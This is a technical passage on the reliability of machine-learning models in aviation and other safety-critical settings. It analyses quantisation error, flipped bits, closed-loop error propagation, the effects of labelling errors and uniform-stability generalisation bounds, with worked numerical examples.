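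A proven bound on the difference is more useful because engineers can combine it with proofs they already have. Suppose the trained model's outputs stay within ε of each other on some input region, and the inference model differs from it by at most η there. Then the inference model's outputs stay within ε + 2η of each other, since each output can be off by η. For a classifier, the inference model gives the same label as the trained model if the trained model's top score leads the next by more than 2η.

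In *Zonotopic Analysis of Quantization Error in Neural Networks*, Debbas, Goubault and Putot (2026) computed such bounds for ten of the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks. They quantised each network to 6, 8 and 10 bits and used five sizes of input region, for a total of 150 runs per method. Their method encloses the possible values at each layer in a zonotope, a shape described by a centre and a list of error terms, so it keeps track of which values vary together. An optional refinement adds constraints that exclude impossible values. They compared both versions with the symbolic mode of an earlier tool, QEBVerif. The table gives the average width of the proven interval for the difference between the original and quantised outputs.

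| Each input may vary by | Plain zonotopes | Constrained zonotopes | QEBVerif, symbolic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.012 | 2.3 | 1.4 | 8.5 |
| 0.023 | 7.7 | 4.7 | 14.9 |
| 0.051 | 175.0 | 111.9 | 74.0 |
| 0.074 | 512.2 | 326.5 | 194.4 |
| 0.102 | 1,108.4 | 705.6 | 435.0 |

Making the input region nearly nine times as wide makes the constrained bound about 500 times as wide. Little of that growth can come from quantisation. At 0.074, both zonotope bounds vary by less than 0.3% between 6 and 10 bits, although finer steps should greatly reduce the true error, so the bounds there mostly reflect the looseness of the method.

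Most of the excess width presumably builds up in the approximations at each layer. The method also bounds the two networks separately and then subtracts, which allows them different inputs, much as interval propagation does with two units of one network. But the average width hardly changed (361.18 against 361.11) when Debbas and colleagues made both networks share their input variables. The small-region results are more useful, though all 150 runs were centred on the same input point. Whether a width of 1.4 could change a turn advisory depends on the gap between the network's best two scores.

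### Flipped bits

Radiation or an electrical disturbance can flip a bit in memory while the model is in use. How much this matters depends on which bit it is. A 32-bit floating-point number has one sign bit, eight exponent bits that set its scale, and 23 fraction bits that set its digits. For the slope 1.99:

| Flipped bit | Slope afterwards | Output at x = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest fraction bit | 1.99, changed by about 0.0000001 | 5.97 |
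| Sign bit | −1.99 | −5.97 |
| Second-highest exponent bit | about 10⁻¹⁹ | practically 0 |
| Highest exponent bit | "not a number" | "not a number" |

Most weights in a network are smaller than 1, and flipping the highest exponent bit of such a weight is worse than flipping its sign. It multiplies the weight by 2¹²⁸, which turns 0.5 into about 1.7 × 10³⁸. A simple range check would catch a number that large, but not a flipped sign.

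Storing weights as 8-bit integers limits the damage a flipped bit can do. The quantised slope 2.00 is 8 steps of 0.25. Flipping the sign bit gives −120 steps, or −30, which is the worst result any single flip can produce. The smallest possible change is larger than before quantisation, though, because it moves the slope by a whole step, from 2.00 to 2.25. *The Weight of a Bit* (2026) cites an earlier simulation in which pruned networks were more sensitive to flipped bits because they had less redundancy.

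In fault injection, engineers deliberately flip bits in a model's parameters, run the damaged model on test inputs, and count how often the output leaves its tolerance. An ACAS Xu network with 13,000 parameters of 8 bits each has about 104,000 bits, few enough to flip every one in turn. The image classifier VGG16 would have 1.1 billion at the same precision, so engineers would have to test a sample.

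*A Radiation-Hardened, Fault-Aware Quantized Neural Network That Self-Heals* (2026) uses a more realistic fault than a single bit flip. Its simulation of a radiation strike flips a run of m neighbouring bits at a random position in the stored 8-bit weights and biases (a bias is a constant that a unit adds to its sum). The probability of each m is proportional to m⁻²·², up to a maximum of 256. The median strike flips one bit and the mean is 2.65. An experiment with single flips would leave out the 33% of strikes that flip more than one bit, which include the worst. That share matches an earlier study, whose figures also came from a simulator. About 4% of strikes are longer than eight bits and must therefore damage at least two weights.

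Triple modular redundancy protects a parameter by storing three copies and taking a majority vote. *Efficient Triple Modular Redundancy for Reliability Enhancement of DNNs Using Explainable AI* (2025) triplicates only the critical parameters. The vote corrects a fault in one copy, but a burst long enough to reach two adjacent copies can corrupt both in the same way, and the vote then returns the wrong value. The copies should therefore not be stored next to each other in memory.

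Fault injection estimates how often a strike leads to a failure. To get a failure rate, engineers also need the rate of strikes, which depends on the chip and its surroundings. *Characterizing the Fault Response of the Intel Neural Compute Stick 2* (2026) warns that fault rates measured on reprogrammable chips do not translate directly to packaged accelerators. Random faults are milder than deliberate ones. *Understanding Fault Tolerance of Adversarially Robust Pruned Models* (2026) cites an attack that cut accuracy by up to 99% by flipping a limited number of bits, without any knowledge of the model.

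### Errors after the model

The effect of an output error, such as one caused by a faulty data link, depends on what receives the output. If a filter averages the last ten outputs, a single error of 1 metre shrinks to 0.1 metres, but a constant error of 1 metre passes through in full. A pilot reading a display may reject an absurd value but accept one that is wrong but plausible.

A controller acts on the number, and its action changes what the model receives next. Let p be an aircraft's distance from the centre line in metres, and suppose that at each step the controller removes a share k of the distance it measures. If the measurement is off by e, then

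p_next = p − k(p + e) = (1 − k)p − ke.

If e can vary freely between −1 and 1 metre, an aircraft that starts on the centre line stays within 1 metre of it when k = 0.5. With k = 1.9, the controller overcorrects so much that an unfavourable sequence of errors can push the aircraft up to 19 metres away. The measurement errors have the same range in both cases, so analysing the model alone would not reveal the difference.

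Closed-loop reachability analysis does the same calculation for realistic systems. It starts from the failure states, such as being off the runway, and works backwards to find every state from which the worst permitted errors could cause a failure within a given time. A system that starts in any other state stays safe for that time under any permitted errors.

Lin, Pinto and Bansal (2025), in *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, applied this to a simulated aircraft taxiing at 5 metres per second. A neural network estimates the aircraft's distance from the centre line and its heading error from images taken by a wing-mounted camera, and a simple controller turns a weighted sum of the two estimates into a steering command. The aircraft fails if it gets 10 metres or more from the centre line within 20 seconds. The team measured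 the network's errors on simulated runway images, set bounds that covered a chosen share of those errors, and then let the errors take the worst values within the bounds at every moment.

From the intended starting position, the aircraft was provably safe with bounds that covered up to 99.68% of the observed errors. With bounds that covered 99.7%, the same controller was unsafe, but other weights for the two estimates kept the aircraft on the runway. Too much weight on the distance made the aircraft overcorrect, as in the example with k = 1.9, and too much weight on the heading let it drift off course even though the estimates showed it as aligned.

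The proof does not cover the roughly one error in 300 that was larger than the 99.68% bound. It is also pessimistic, since real errors are unlikely to take their worst values for 20 seconds straight. Random trials, by contrast, are too optimistic. In a second case study, on a rover that avoids obstacles, Lin and colleagues simulated 10,000 random trajectories from each starting state and missed many of the unsafe states that their analysis had found.

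The taxiing proof depends only on the size of the errors, so engineers can quantise the network without redoing the proof as long as the combined error from sensor noise, quantisation and the data link stays within the proof's error bounds.

Proofs about single outputs cannot replace this kind of analysis. Verification tools now solve all the standard ACAS Xu problems, but those problems concern one advisory at a time. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, worked backwards from near-collisions, in which the aircraft are less than 500 feet apart horizontally with no vertical separation. They assumed perfect sensors, an aircraft that follows every advisory immediately, and an intruder that flies straight at constant speed. Even so, they found cases in which the early prototype's networks steered the aircraft into a collision.

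### What the two kinds of stability can reduce

A small Lipschitz constant reduces the effect of errors that reach the model through its input, such as the rounding of a sensor reading. It does not limit the effect of changes to the model itself. For example, a flipped bit in a bias of the last layer shifts the output by the same amount for every input and leaves the Lipschitz constant unchanged. Small stretching factors in the individual layers help more, because they also damp rounding errors from earlier layers.

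Neither kind of stability limits the effect of errors added after the last layer until feedback returns them as part of the next input. In a feedback loop, a small Lipschitz constant keeps the model from reacting too sharply, but a constant that is too small makes the model inaccurate. For example, a network that estimates the distance from the centre line needs a slope of about 1 with respect to that distance, or its estimates will be wrong.

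A stable learning algorithm does not directly reduce any of these disturbances, because they leave the training set unchanged. Training matters only if engineers use it as a remedy. Quantisation-aware training simulates rounding while the network learns, and *Mitigating multiple single-event upsets during deep neural network inference using fault-aware training* (2025) describes a similar method for flipped bits. Both methods change the learning algorithm, so engineers have to reassess its stability.

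## How noise, replaced data points and labelling errors change what is learned

In the four-point example, EASA's three kinds of training-data perturbation (additive noise, replaced data points and labelling errors) all move the slope away from 1.99, but by very different amounts.

| Change to the training set | Σxy | Σx² | Slope | Output at x = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.7 | 30 | 1.99 | 5.97 |
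| Noise raises the last label from 7.8 to 7.9 | 60.1 | 30 | 2.003 | 6.01 |
| (1, 2.0) replaces (4, 7.8) | 30.5 | 15 | 2.033 | 6.10 |
| Someone records 7.8 as 0.78 | 31.62 | 30 | 1.054 | 3.16 |

The labelling error nearly halves the slope and therefore every output. The model's output is 0.94 too low at x = 1 and 3.74 too low at x = 4. A sensor error in operation affects outputs only until the next clean reading, but a wrong label keeps affecting them until someone corrects it and retrains the model.

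### Leverage

If the label at xᵢ is wrong by e, Σxy changes by xᵢe, so the slope changes by xᵢe/Σx². The effect depends on where the error occurs as well as on its size. Statisticians call xᵢ²/Σx² the leverage of the point. It is the amount by which the model's output at xᵢ moves when the label there moves by 1. Here is what a misplaced decimal point does at each of the four points:

| Label recorded | Error | Leverage | New slope |
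|---|---|---|---|
| 0.21 instead of 2.1 | −1.89 | 0.03 | 1.927 |
| 0.39 instead of 3.9 | −3.51 | 0.13 | 1.756 |
| 0.62 instead of 6.2 | −5.58 | 0.30 | 1.432 |
| 0.78 instead of 7.8 | −7.02 | 0.53 | 1.054 |

The error in the last row is 3.7 times as large as the one in the first row, but it moves the slope 15 times as far. In linear models with many inputs, unusual examples tend to have high leverage. A wrong label on one of the few foggy approaches in a data set can therefore change the model more than a wrong label on one of thousands of clear ones.

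High leverage also makes a labelling error harder to find. EASA expects applicants to analyse a model's errors on the training data to identify and mitigate systematic ones. With the last label recorded as 0.78, the errors on the four points are 1.05, 1.79, 3.04 and −3.44. The wrong label has pulled the line so far towards itself that the third point, whose label is correct, has an error almost as large.

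Replacing a data point can do harm even if the new point is accurate. Without (4, 7.8), the slope is 2.036, and adding (1, 2.0) only brings it to 2.033, so nearly all of the change comes from losing the old point. The replacement also halves Σx², which doubles the effect of any later error in the remaining labels. An error of 0.1 at x = 3 would have moved the slope by 0.01 before the replacement and moves it by 0.02 afterwards. Data cleaning can cause this kind of damage because a valid point at the edge of the data is easily mistaken for an outlier. EASA's list of data errors includes those that people or tools introduce when they remove presupposed outliers.

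### Random and systematic errors

Suppose every label is off by 0.5, with a random sign. The errors partly cancel, and the slope typically moves by 0.5/√30, or about 0.09. With 400 points spread over the same four inputs, the slope typically moves by about 0.009, because Σx² grows in proportion to the number of points, while the combined effect of the random errors grows only with its square root.

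If every label is 0.5 too high, the errors don't cancel. The slope rises by 0.5 × 10/30 = 0.17, to 2.16, whether there are 400 points or 400 million. The algorithm learns the errors because they follow a rule. A test set from the same annotators won't reveal the problem, because its labels are also 0.5 too high. The model with the slope of 2.16 even scores better on that test set than the model with the correct slope.

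Most annotation processes, including newer ones that use language models, produce both random and systematic errors. According to *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026), ambiguous texts, inconsistent human judgements and randomness in a language model's answers lead to random errors. A language model that consistently gives higher scores than human annotators makes a systematic error.

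Errors can also affect the features, the input values of the training examples. Data-mining researchers call these errors attribute noise and call wrong labels class noise, as in *Noisy Data in Data Mining*, a web guide from the SCI2S research group at the University of Granada. Random noise on features does not average out as well as random noise on numerical labels. The slope formula squares the features in its denominator, so random errors increase the denominator on average. If the recorded inputs have random errors with a standard deviation of 0.5, the average of x² rises from 7.5 to 7.75. In a large data set with this spread, the slope falls to 1.99 × 7.5/7.75 = 1.93, and collecting more data of the same quality doesn't correct this.

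Whether a slope of 1.93 is worse than 1.99 depends on the sensor used in operation. If that sensor is as noisy as the one that recorded the training data, the model with a slope of 1.93 has the smaller average squared error. If the aircraft carries a less noisy sensor, the 1.93 model's outputs will be too low.

Labels that are categories cause a further problem. A number can be too high or too low, but a wrong category is always a move away from the truth, so even purely random mistakes bias a model's predictions, as *Sources of Uncertainty in Supervised Machine Learning* (2023) shows. Suppose 2% of bearings fail within a month, and technicians record the wrong outcome for 5% of all bearings, whether or not the bearing failed. The recorded failure rate is

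0.02 × 0.95 + 0.98 × 0.05 = 6.8%.

A model that learns this rate overestimates the risk more than threefold, no matter how many records it is trained on. The two kinds of labelling error don't cancel out because healthy bearings far outnumber failed ones, so more healthy bearings are recorded as failed than the reverse.

Labelling errors change the label probabilities more easily than they change which label is most frequent. With ten classes and errors spread evenly over the nine wrong ones, the correct label stays the most frequent until 90% of labels are wrong. If annotators always mistake one class for the same other class, for example trucks for cars, the correct label loses its majority when 50% of that class's labels are wrong. Class-dependent errors can therefore change a model's answers at a much lower error rate than evenly spread ones.

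### How often labels are wrong

In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) examined the test sets of ten widely used image, text and audio data sets. An algorithm flagged likely errors by comparing each label with the predictions of a model that had not been trained on that example. Five paid workers then checked each flagged example, except in two very large data sets, where they checked a random sample of the flagged examples. The team counted a label as wrong if fewer than three of the five workers agreed with it.

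By this measure, the error rate ranged from 0.15% for handwritten digits to 10.12% for quick sketches, and averaged at least 3.3%. The average is a lower bound because nobody checked the labels that the algorithm had passed. For ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, the team found 2,916 wrong labels among 50,000. The workers agreed on a single different label for only 1,428 of these. For the rest, they thought that two labels fitted or that neither did, or they could not agree.

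Driving data have different problems, because annotators must find every object and draw a box around it before naming it. Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2025), in *From Label Error Detection to Correction*, relabelled the pedestrians in KITTI, a set of street images that researchers use to train and test driving systems. They found at least 18% of the pedestrian labels were missing or inaccurate. Drawing each new box and checking what it contained took nearly four minutes of human work. Automatic error detection takes less work, but even the best methods missed up to 66% of the errors.

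The same group extended the work to four data sets in *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (Penquitt, Klees and colleagues, 2026), with at least eleven people judging the class of each object. The table gives the errors as percentages of the number of original labels. "Clear objects" are at least 40 pixels high, and the annotators largely agreed on their class (a probability of 0.8 or more).

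| Data set | Missing, all objects | Missing, clear objects | Misaligned box, clear objects | Wrong class, clear objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI (driving) | 57.4% | 2.4% | 5.5% | 1.2% |
| Cityscapes (driving) | 8.4% | 3.6% | 2.1% | 0.1% |
| COCO (everyday scenes) | 44.1% | 7.3% | 9.5% | 0.3% |
| Pascal VOC (everyday scenes) | 11.6% | 2.4% | 4.1% | 0.1% |

The 57.4% for KITTI includes objects in regions that KITTI's creators had deliberately marked as "don't care", so part of it reflects a labelling rule rather than carelessness. Still, the comparison shows that the errors are not random. Annotators mostly missed small, partly hidden or crowded objects, and the share of missing objects drops sharply when only clear ones are counted. Experts who checked a sample of KITTI images found that the original labels had missed 41.5% of the visible objects and the new ones still missed 11.6%.

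Penquitt and colleagues also tested automatic error detection on these real errors. The best method took the objects that a detector had found but the annotators had not labelled, and ranked them by the detector's confidence. At its best setting on Cityscapes, it found 44% of the errors, and 28% of its warnings were correct. More elaborate methods did worse, although earlier work had reported good results for them on simulated errors. Simulating errors by randomly changing labels is therefore a poor substitute for checking real labels.

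### What neural networks learn from wrong labels

The leverages in the four-point example add up to 1, the number of parameters. In a linear model with four parameters they would generally add up to 4, so each of the four points would have a leverage of 1 and the model would reproduce every recorded label, right or wrong. Large neural networks aren't linear, but they often have far more parameters than training examples and can also reproduce wrong labels.

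In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016), Zhang, Bengio and colleagues gave random labels to all the training images in CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and trained several networks on them without changing the networks' settings. A network with 1.65 million parameters learned all the random labels but classified only 9.78% of the test images correctly, about what guessing would achieve. With the true labels, the same network also learned the whole training set, and it classified 85.75% of the test images correctly. On ImageNet, a network reproduced 95.2% of about a million random labels from 1,000 classes.

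Analysing the training errors of a network like this would not reveal wrong labels, because it makes no training errors. Training time is not much of a warning either, since random labels lengthened it only by a small constant factor. Regularisation, a group of techniques that discourage overly complicated fits, did not reliably prevent memorisation. According to *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026), in most cases the networks still fitted random labels extremely well with regularisation. Yet the same kinds of network do well on new images when trained on correct labels, so good results on clean data are no evidence that a network will resist bad data.

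Zhang and colleagues also replaced only a share of the CIFAR-10 labels with random ones. The networks fitted the training set perfectly at every level of corruption, and their error on test images rose steadily to 90% for fully random labels. The error would have risen less if the networks had only averaged the labels of similar images. When random classes replace 80% of the labels, 28% of the images in a class still have the correct label, because some random labels are correct by chance, and only 8% have any particular wrong one. A vote among many similar images would therefore nearly always give the right answer. The networks learned the remaining pattern but also memorised the individual wrong labels, which presumably affected their answers on similar new images.

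Learning a pattern of labelling errors differs from memorising single mistakes because the pattern carries over to inputs that don't resemble any particular mislabelled example. In *Convolutional Network Fabric Pruning With Label Noise* (2022), networks hardly learned the pattern when the errors were uniformly random or depended only on the class, but they did learn it when the errors had more structure. The study was designed to find label noise that would bias the networks, so it shows that such noise exists, not how common it is.

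Medical images give similar results. In *Label noise in segmentation networks*, Vorontsov and Kadoury (2021) added errors to the outlines that mark tumours on brain scans. The methods they tested were robust or fairly robust to unbiased errors but sensitive to biased ones. If the outlines are sometimes too wide and sometimes too narrow, the average boundary is still in the right place, but if they are always too wide, the network learns to draw wide outlines.

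These two experiments used artificial errors, but Northcutt and colleagues studied real ones by testing existing networks on the mislabelled test images in ImageNet and CIFAR-10. Larger networks agreed with the wrong labels more often than smaller ones did, and with the corrected labels less often. The networks had not seen these images in training, so they had probably learned a pattern of errors common to the training and test sets. Correcting the labels did not change the ranking of the networks on the full test sets. But if mislabelled images became only 6% more prevalent in ImageNet, ResNet-18 would outperform the larger ResNet-50 on corrected labels.

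Detectors also seem to learn which objects annotators leave out. Penquitt and colleagues scored three detectors trained on KITTI's original labels against both the old and the new labels. Their average precision, a score from 0 to 100 that reflects both missed objects and false detections, fell from between 65 and 79 on the old labels to about 27 on the new ones. Grounding DINO, a general detector that searches for objects described in words, rose from 29 to 39, probably because many of its supposed false detections were real objects that nobody had labelled. The comparison changes only the labels used for scoring, so it does not show how well the same detectors would do after training on the new labels.

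### Accidents and deliberate changes

A label of 0.78 instead of 7.8 has the same effect on the model whether it is a typing error or sabotage. But accidents, unlike sabotage, happen without regard to their effect, so engineers can estimate how often they occur and calculate the average damage. If a misplaced decimal point is equally likely at each of the four data points, the slope falls by 0.45 on average.

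An adversary can choose the change that does the most harm, so engineers need to consider the worst possible change rather than the average. If a range check rejects labels outside 0 to 10, the worst change to a single label is to record 7.8 as 0, which lowers the slope by 1.04, to 0.95. Without a range check, changing a single label can move the slope by any amount.

More data help against random errors, but not necessarily against errors chosen to do the most damage. If every label may be off by up to 0.5, the worst case is that all labels are 0.5 too high, which changes the slope by 0.17 with either four points or 400. Accidental errors with a common cause, such as a miscalibrated instrument, can therefore be as harmful as an adversary who works within the same limits. An average-case analysis that treats the errors as independent would badly underestimate that harm.

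Whether labelling errors are random or deliberate also affects how useful a spot check is. Suppose 100 labels in a million are wrong. An inspector who checks 1,000 labels at random has less than a 10% chance of finding even one of them. If the errors are random, missing them hardly matters, because so small a number is unlikely to change the model much. If someone chose them, they may all concern the same rare and dangerous situation. Ruling out harm from such errors would take a guarantee that covers every possible choice of 100 labels.

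## Bounding the effect of one training point mathematically

A guarantee about one wrong label can be extended to any 100 wrong labels. If replacing one training point never changes the loss on any example by more than γ, then replacing 100 points, one after another, never changes it by more than 100γ. Suppose the loss runs from 0 to 1 and there are a million training points. If γ is 2/1,000,000, the 100 wrong labels can change the loss by at most 0.0002. If γ is 2/√1,000,000, the limit is 0.2, which could turn a good model into a poor one.

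Learning theorists are interested in γ mainly because it also limits how much worse a model does on new data than on its training data.

### Uniform stability

Bousquet and Elisseeff (2002), in *Stability and Generalization*, define uniform stability by removing a point. Let S\i be the training set S without its i-th point, and let ℓ(f, z) be the loss of a model f on an example z. A learning algorithm A has uniform stability β if

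|ℓ(A(S), z) − ℓ(A(S\i), z)| ≤ β

for every training set S, every i and every example z. Replacing a point means removing it and adding another, which changes the loss by at most 2β. Most later papers define stability by replacement and call the limit γ, so γ is at most 2β.

The word "every" makes this a demanding definition. It covers training sets that nobody would ever collect, and it covers the example that depends most on the missing point. Weaker definitions use averages:

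- Hypothesis stability is the average change in loss over random training sets and random new examples.
- Leave-one-out stability, or pointwise hypothesis stability, is the average change in loss on the removed point itself.

A nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives each input the label of the closest training point, shows how much the definitions can differ. Removing one of 10,000 training points can change the answer only for inputs that were closest to that point. A random new input has, on average, a 1 in 10,000 chance of being one of them, so the hypothesis stability is excellent. But an input right next to the removed point may go from correct to wrong, so β is as large as the loss itself.

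The definition is a problem for classifiers if the loss is 0 for a correct label and 1 for a wrong one. A single changed prediction changes the loss by 1, so β can only be 0 or 1, and it is 0 only if the algorithm ignores its data. Bousquet and Elisseeff avoid this by using the numerical score behind the label. Their loss is 1 if the label is wrong and falls linearly to 0 as the score for the correct label rises to a chosen margin. If removing a point moves every score by at most 0.001 and the margin is 0.1, β is at most 0.01.

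### From stability to new data

The training error is a model's average loss on S. The true error is its average loss on new examples from the same source, and the difference between the two is the generalisation gap.

Stability limits the average gap between true error and training error. Replacing one training point with a new example z′ shows why. The original model was not trained on z′, so its expected loss on z′ is the expected true error. After the swap, z′ is a training point like any other, so the new model's expected loss on it is the expected training error. The two training sets differ by one point, so the two losses on z′ differ by at most 2β. Averaged over random training sets, the gap is therefore at most 2β.

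A company has only one training set, though, and it might be an unlucky one. McDiarmid's inequality deals with this. If a quantity depends on n independent data points, and replacing any one of them changes the quantity by at most c, then the quantity exceeds its average by t or more with probability at most

exp(−2t²/(nc²)).

Here the quantity is the gap. Replacing a training point changes the true error by at most 2β. It changes the training error by at most 2β + M/n, where M is the largest possible loss, because one of the n terms now belongs to a different example. So c = 4β + M/n. Setting the probability equal to δ and solving for t gives Bousquet and Elisseeff's bound. With probability at least 1 − δ,

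gap ≤ 2β + (4nβ + M)√(ln(1/δ)/(2n)).

(This δ is a probability of failure, not a distance between inputs.)

With n = 10,000, M = 1 and δ = 0.01, the square root is 0.0152. If β = 1/n, the bound is 0.0002 + 5 × 0.0152, or about 0.076, so a model with a training error of 0.05 would have a true error below 0.13. If β = 1/√n, the bound is 0.02 + 401 × 0.0152, or about 6.1, which is useless because the loss never exceeds 1. If β shrinks only as 1/√n, the bound stays above 6 for every n, so more data would not help.

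With β = 0, the bound is still 0.015 because of ordinary sampling error. Klochkov and Zhivotovskiy (2021) point out in *Stability and Deviation Optimal Risk Bounds with Convergence Rate O(1/n)* that this error appears even for an algorithm that always returns the same decision rule.

The weaker definitions also give bounds, but these loosen quickly as δ, the permitted failure probability, shrinks. For the nearest-neighbour classifier, hypothesis stability guarantees with 99% confidence that the true error is within 0.19 of the leave-one-out error (the average loss on each point for a model trained without it). Reducing δ from one in a hundred to one in a million increases the 0.19 to 19. Under uniform stability with β = 1/n, the same change raises the bound only from 0.076 to 0.13.

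### Stability from a penalty

An algorithm that only minimises the training error may be unstable. In the four-point example, the slope is Σxy/Σx². If three of the inputs were close to zero, the fourth point would almost entirely determine the slope, and adding more points near zero would not change that.

Ridge regression adds a penalty on steep slopes. It minimises Σ(y − wx)² + Kw², which gives

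w = Σxy/(Σx² + K).

The denominator is now at least K for any data. With K = 30, the correct labels give a slope of 59.7/60 = 0.995, and recording 7.8 as 0.78 gives 31.62/60 = 0.527. The wrong label moves the slope by 0.47 instead of 0.94, but the penalty also halves the slope from the correct labels. Since the correct labels are all close to 2x, the ridge model trained on them is slightly worse than the ordinary model trained with the wrong label, whose slope is 1.054.

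More data reduces this trade-off. With 400 points spread over the same four inputs, Σx² is 3,000, and a penalty of 30 lowers the slope only from 1.99 to 1.97. The wrong label moves the slope by about 0.009 with or without the penalty.

Bousquet and Elisseeff prove a general bound for such methods. They divide the sum of losses by n and write the penalty as λw², so K = λn. Suppose that inputs are at most κ in size and that labels and predictions lie between 0 and B. Removing one point takes one term out of the objective, and the slope of that term with respect to w is at most 2Bκ/n. The penalty gives the objective a curvature of at least 2λ, so its minimum moves by at most the slope divided by the curvature, which is Bκ/(λn). The loss on any example changes by at most 2Bκ times that distance, and therefore

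β ≤ 2κ²B²/(λn).

So β shrinks with more data and with a stronger penalty. In the four-point example, with inputs up to 4 and labels up to 10, the formula gives 2 × 16 × 100/30, or about 107. The squared loss in this example cannot exceed 100, so the bound is uninformative.

The formula also gives too loose a bound for larger data sets. With K fixed at 30, λn is 30 for both four and 400 points, so the bound stays the same, although the actual damage from the wrong label fell from 0.47 to 0.009. The bound doesn't improve because it must also cover a training set with one input at 4 and 399 near zero, which is just as sensitive as a set of four points.

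The bound shrinks only if K grows with n. If λ stays constant, K grows as fast as Σx², and the slope stays too low however much data there are. A common compromise is to let λ shrink as 1/√n. The error from the penalty then disappears slowly and β is of order 1/√n, but the 2002 bound fails in this case.

### Sharper bounds

Feldman and Vondrák (2018), in *Generalization Bounds for Uniformly Stable Algorithms*, note that for several standard convex problems the best expected error requires a γ of order 1/√n. (A convex problem has a bowl-shaped objective, without separate valleys in which training can get stuck.) For a loss between 0 and 1, they prove that the gap stays below

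8√((2γ + 1/n) ln(8/δ))

with probability at least 1 − δ. They also prove that the average of the squared gap is at most 16γ² + 2/n.

The 2002 argument gives a looser bound than necessary because it does not use the fact that, in a stable algorithm, the training points' contributions to the gap are almost uncorrelated. The gap is the average of these n contributions, one for each training point. Bousquet, Klochkov and Zhivotovskiy (2019), in *Sharper Bounds for Uniformly Stable Algorithms*, observe that the argument would give the same bound even if all the contributions were identical apart from sampling error.

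In a second paper, *High probability generalization bounds for uniformly stable algorithms with nearly optimal rate*, Feldman and Vondrák (2019) lowered the bound to the order of

γ log(n) log(n/δ) + √(log(1/δ)/n).

When γ is of order 1/√n, this bound matches the ordinary sampling error except for logarithmic factors. Bousquet and colleagues removed part of the extra logarithmic dependence with a much shorter proof. In an August 2026 preprint, *Logarithmic-Free Moment and Generalization Bounds for Uniformly Stable Algorithms*, Nguyen-Cung and Nguyen removed the rest, leaving γ log(1/δ) plus sampling error. They also reduced the constant. For n = 10,000, the factor multiplying γ in the underlying inequality falls from about 476 to 33 per unit of log(1/δ).

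The table shows the bounds these results give for β = 1/√n, which allows γ = 2/√n, with M = 1 and δ = 0.01. The third column of bounds comes from applying Chebyshev's inequality to the average squared gap, and the last comes from applying Markov's inequality to the 2026 result.

| Training points | Bousquet and Elisseeff | Feldman and Vondrák, 2018 | Feldman and Vondrák, 2018, squared gap | Nguyen-Cung and Nguyen |
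|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 6.1 | 4.1 | 0.81 | 8.3 |
| 1,000,000 | 6.1 | 1.3 | 0.081 | 0.83 |
| 100,000,000 | 6.1 | 0.41 | 0.0081 | 0.083 |

At 10,000 points, the 2026 bound is the loosest of the four because its constant is large enough to outweigh its better rate. The squared-gap bound grows as 1/√δ, where δ is the failure probability, so its apparent lead throughout the comparison doesn't hold when δ is very small. With 100 million points and a δ of one in a million, it rises to 0.81, while the 2026 bound rises only to 0.25.

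Bounds based on γ alone have little room left for improvement. In *A Tight Lower Bound for Uniformly Stable Algorithms*, Liu and Lu (2020) showed that some stable algorithms have a gap of order γ + M/√n. Dewasurendra (2026), in *The Sharp Tail of Uniform Stability*, another August preprint, extends this to small failure probabilities by constructing one algorithm whose gap matches the newest upper bound, up to constants, at nearly every confidence level. The construction is artificial. It typically needs exponentially many random features in n, so that by chance one of them is badly unbalanced in the training set, and the algorithm relies on that feature. Practical algorithms may have much smaller gaps, but proving this would require using more than γ, such as the curvature of the loss or properties of the actual data.

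### Stability of stochastic gradient descent

The ridge bound applies to the exact minimum of the objective. For neural networks, such a minimum is hard to find, so engineers train them by stochastic gradient descent. Each step picks a training example and moves the parameters a short way in the direction that reduces the loss on it. Hardt, Recht and Singer (2015), in *Train faster, generalize better*, derived stability bounds by analyzing these steps.

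Imagine two runs with the same random seed, on training sets that differ in one point. The runs stay identical until that point comes up, which at any given step happens with probability 1/n. Let α be the step size and G the steepest slope of the loss with respect to the parameters. A step on the differing point moves each run by at most αG, so it adds at most 2αG to the distance between them. On all other steps both runs use the same example. If the loss is convex and smooth and the steps are short enough, these shared steps never push the runs apart. The expected distance after T steps is therefore at most 2G/n times the sum of the step sizes, and the loss changes by at most G times the distance:

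γ ≤ (2G²/n)(α₁ + α₂ + … + α_T).

With a constant step size and k passes through the data, T = kn and the bound becomes 2G²αk. For G = 1, α = 0.001 and ten passes, it is 0.02. The bound no longer depends on the number of training points, so collecting more data doesn't improve it unless the engineers also reduce the step size or make fewer passes. Either change may make the model fit less well, a trade-off similar to the one with the ridge penalty.

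If the loss has curvature of at least μ everywhere, which a ridge penalty ensures for a convex loss, each step the two runs share brings their parameters closer together. Then γ is at most 2G²/(μn), however long training lasts.

The loss of a neural network is not convex, and shared steps can push the runs apart. If s limits how fast the gradient changes from one set of parameters to another, each shared step can multiply the distance by up to 1 + αs. For s = 10 and a constant step size of 0.001, that is 1% per step, and over 100,000 steps the factor has 433 digits. Hardt and colleagues avoid this explosion by requiring the step size to fall at least as fast as c/t, where t is the step number. The differing point typically first comes up well into the first pass, and by then the steps are small. With q = sc, they obtain

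γ ≤ ((1 + 1/q)/(n − 1)) · (2cG²)^(1/(q+1)) · T^(q/(q+1)).

For n = 10,000, ten passes and G = c = 1, the bound is 0.089 if s = 1 but 4.1 if s = 10. The bound can therefore be informative for a non-convex loss, but only if the loss is very smooth or the steps shrink very quickly. With c = 1, the step size has already fallen to 0.0001 by the end of the first pass.

Several common training techniques improve these bounds. Gradient clipping, which shortens unusually large gradients, limits G, and dropout lowers the effective G. Weight decay, which shrinks the parameters a little at each step, reduces the effect of s. Averaging the parameters over the whole run halves the bound for convex losses. *Stochastic Gradient Descent with Momentum is Algorithmically Stable* (2026) argues that stability also holds with momentum, which carries part of each step into the next.

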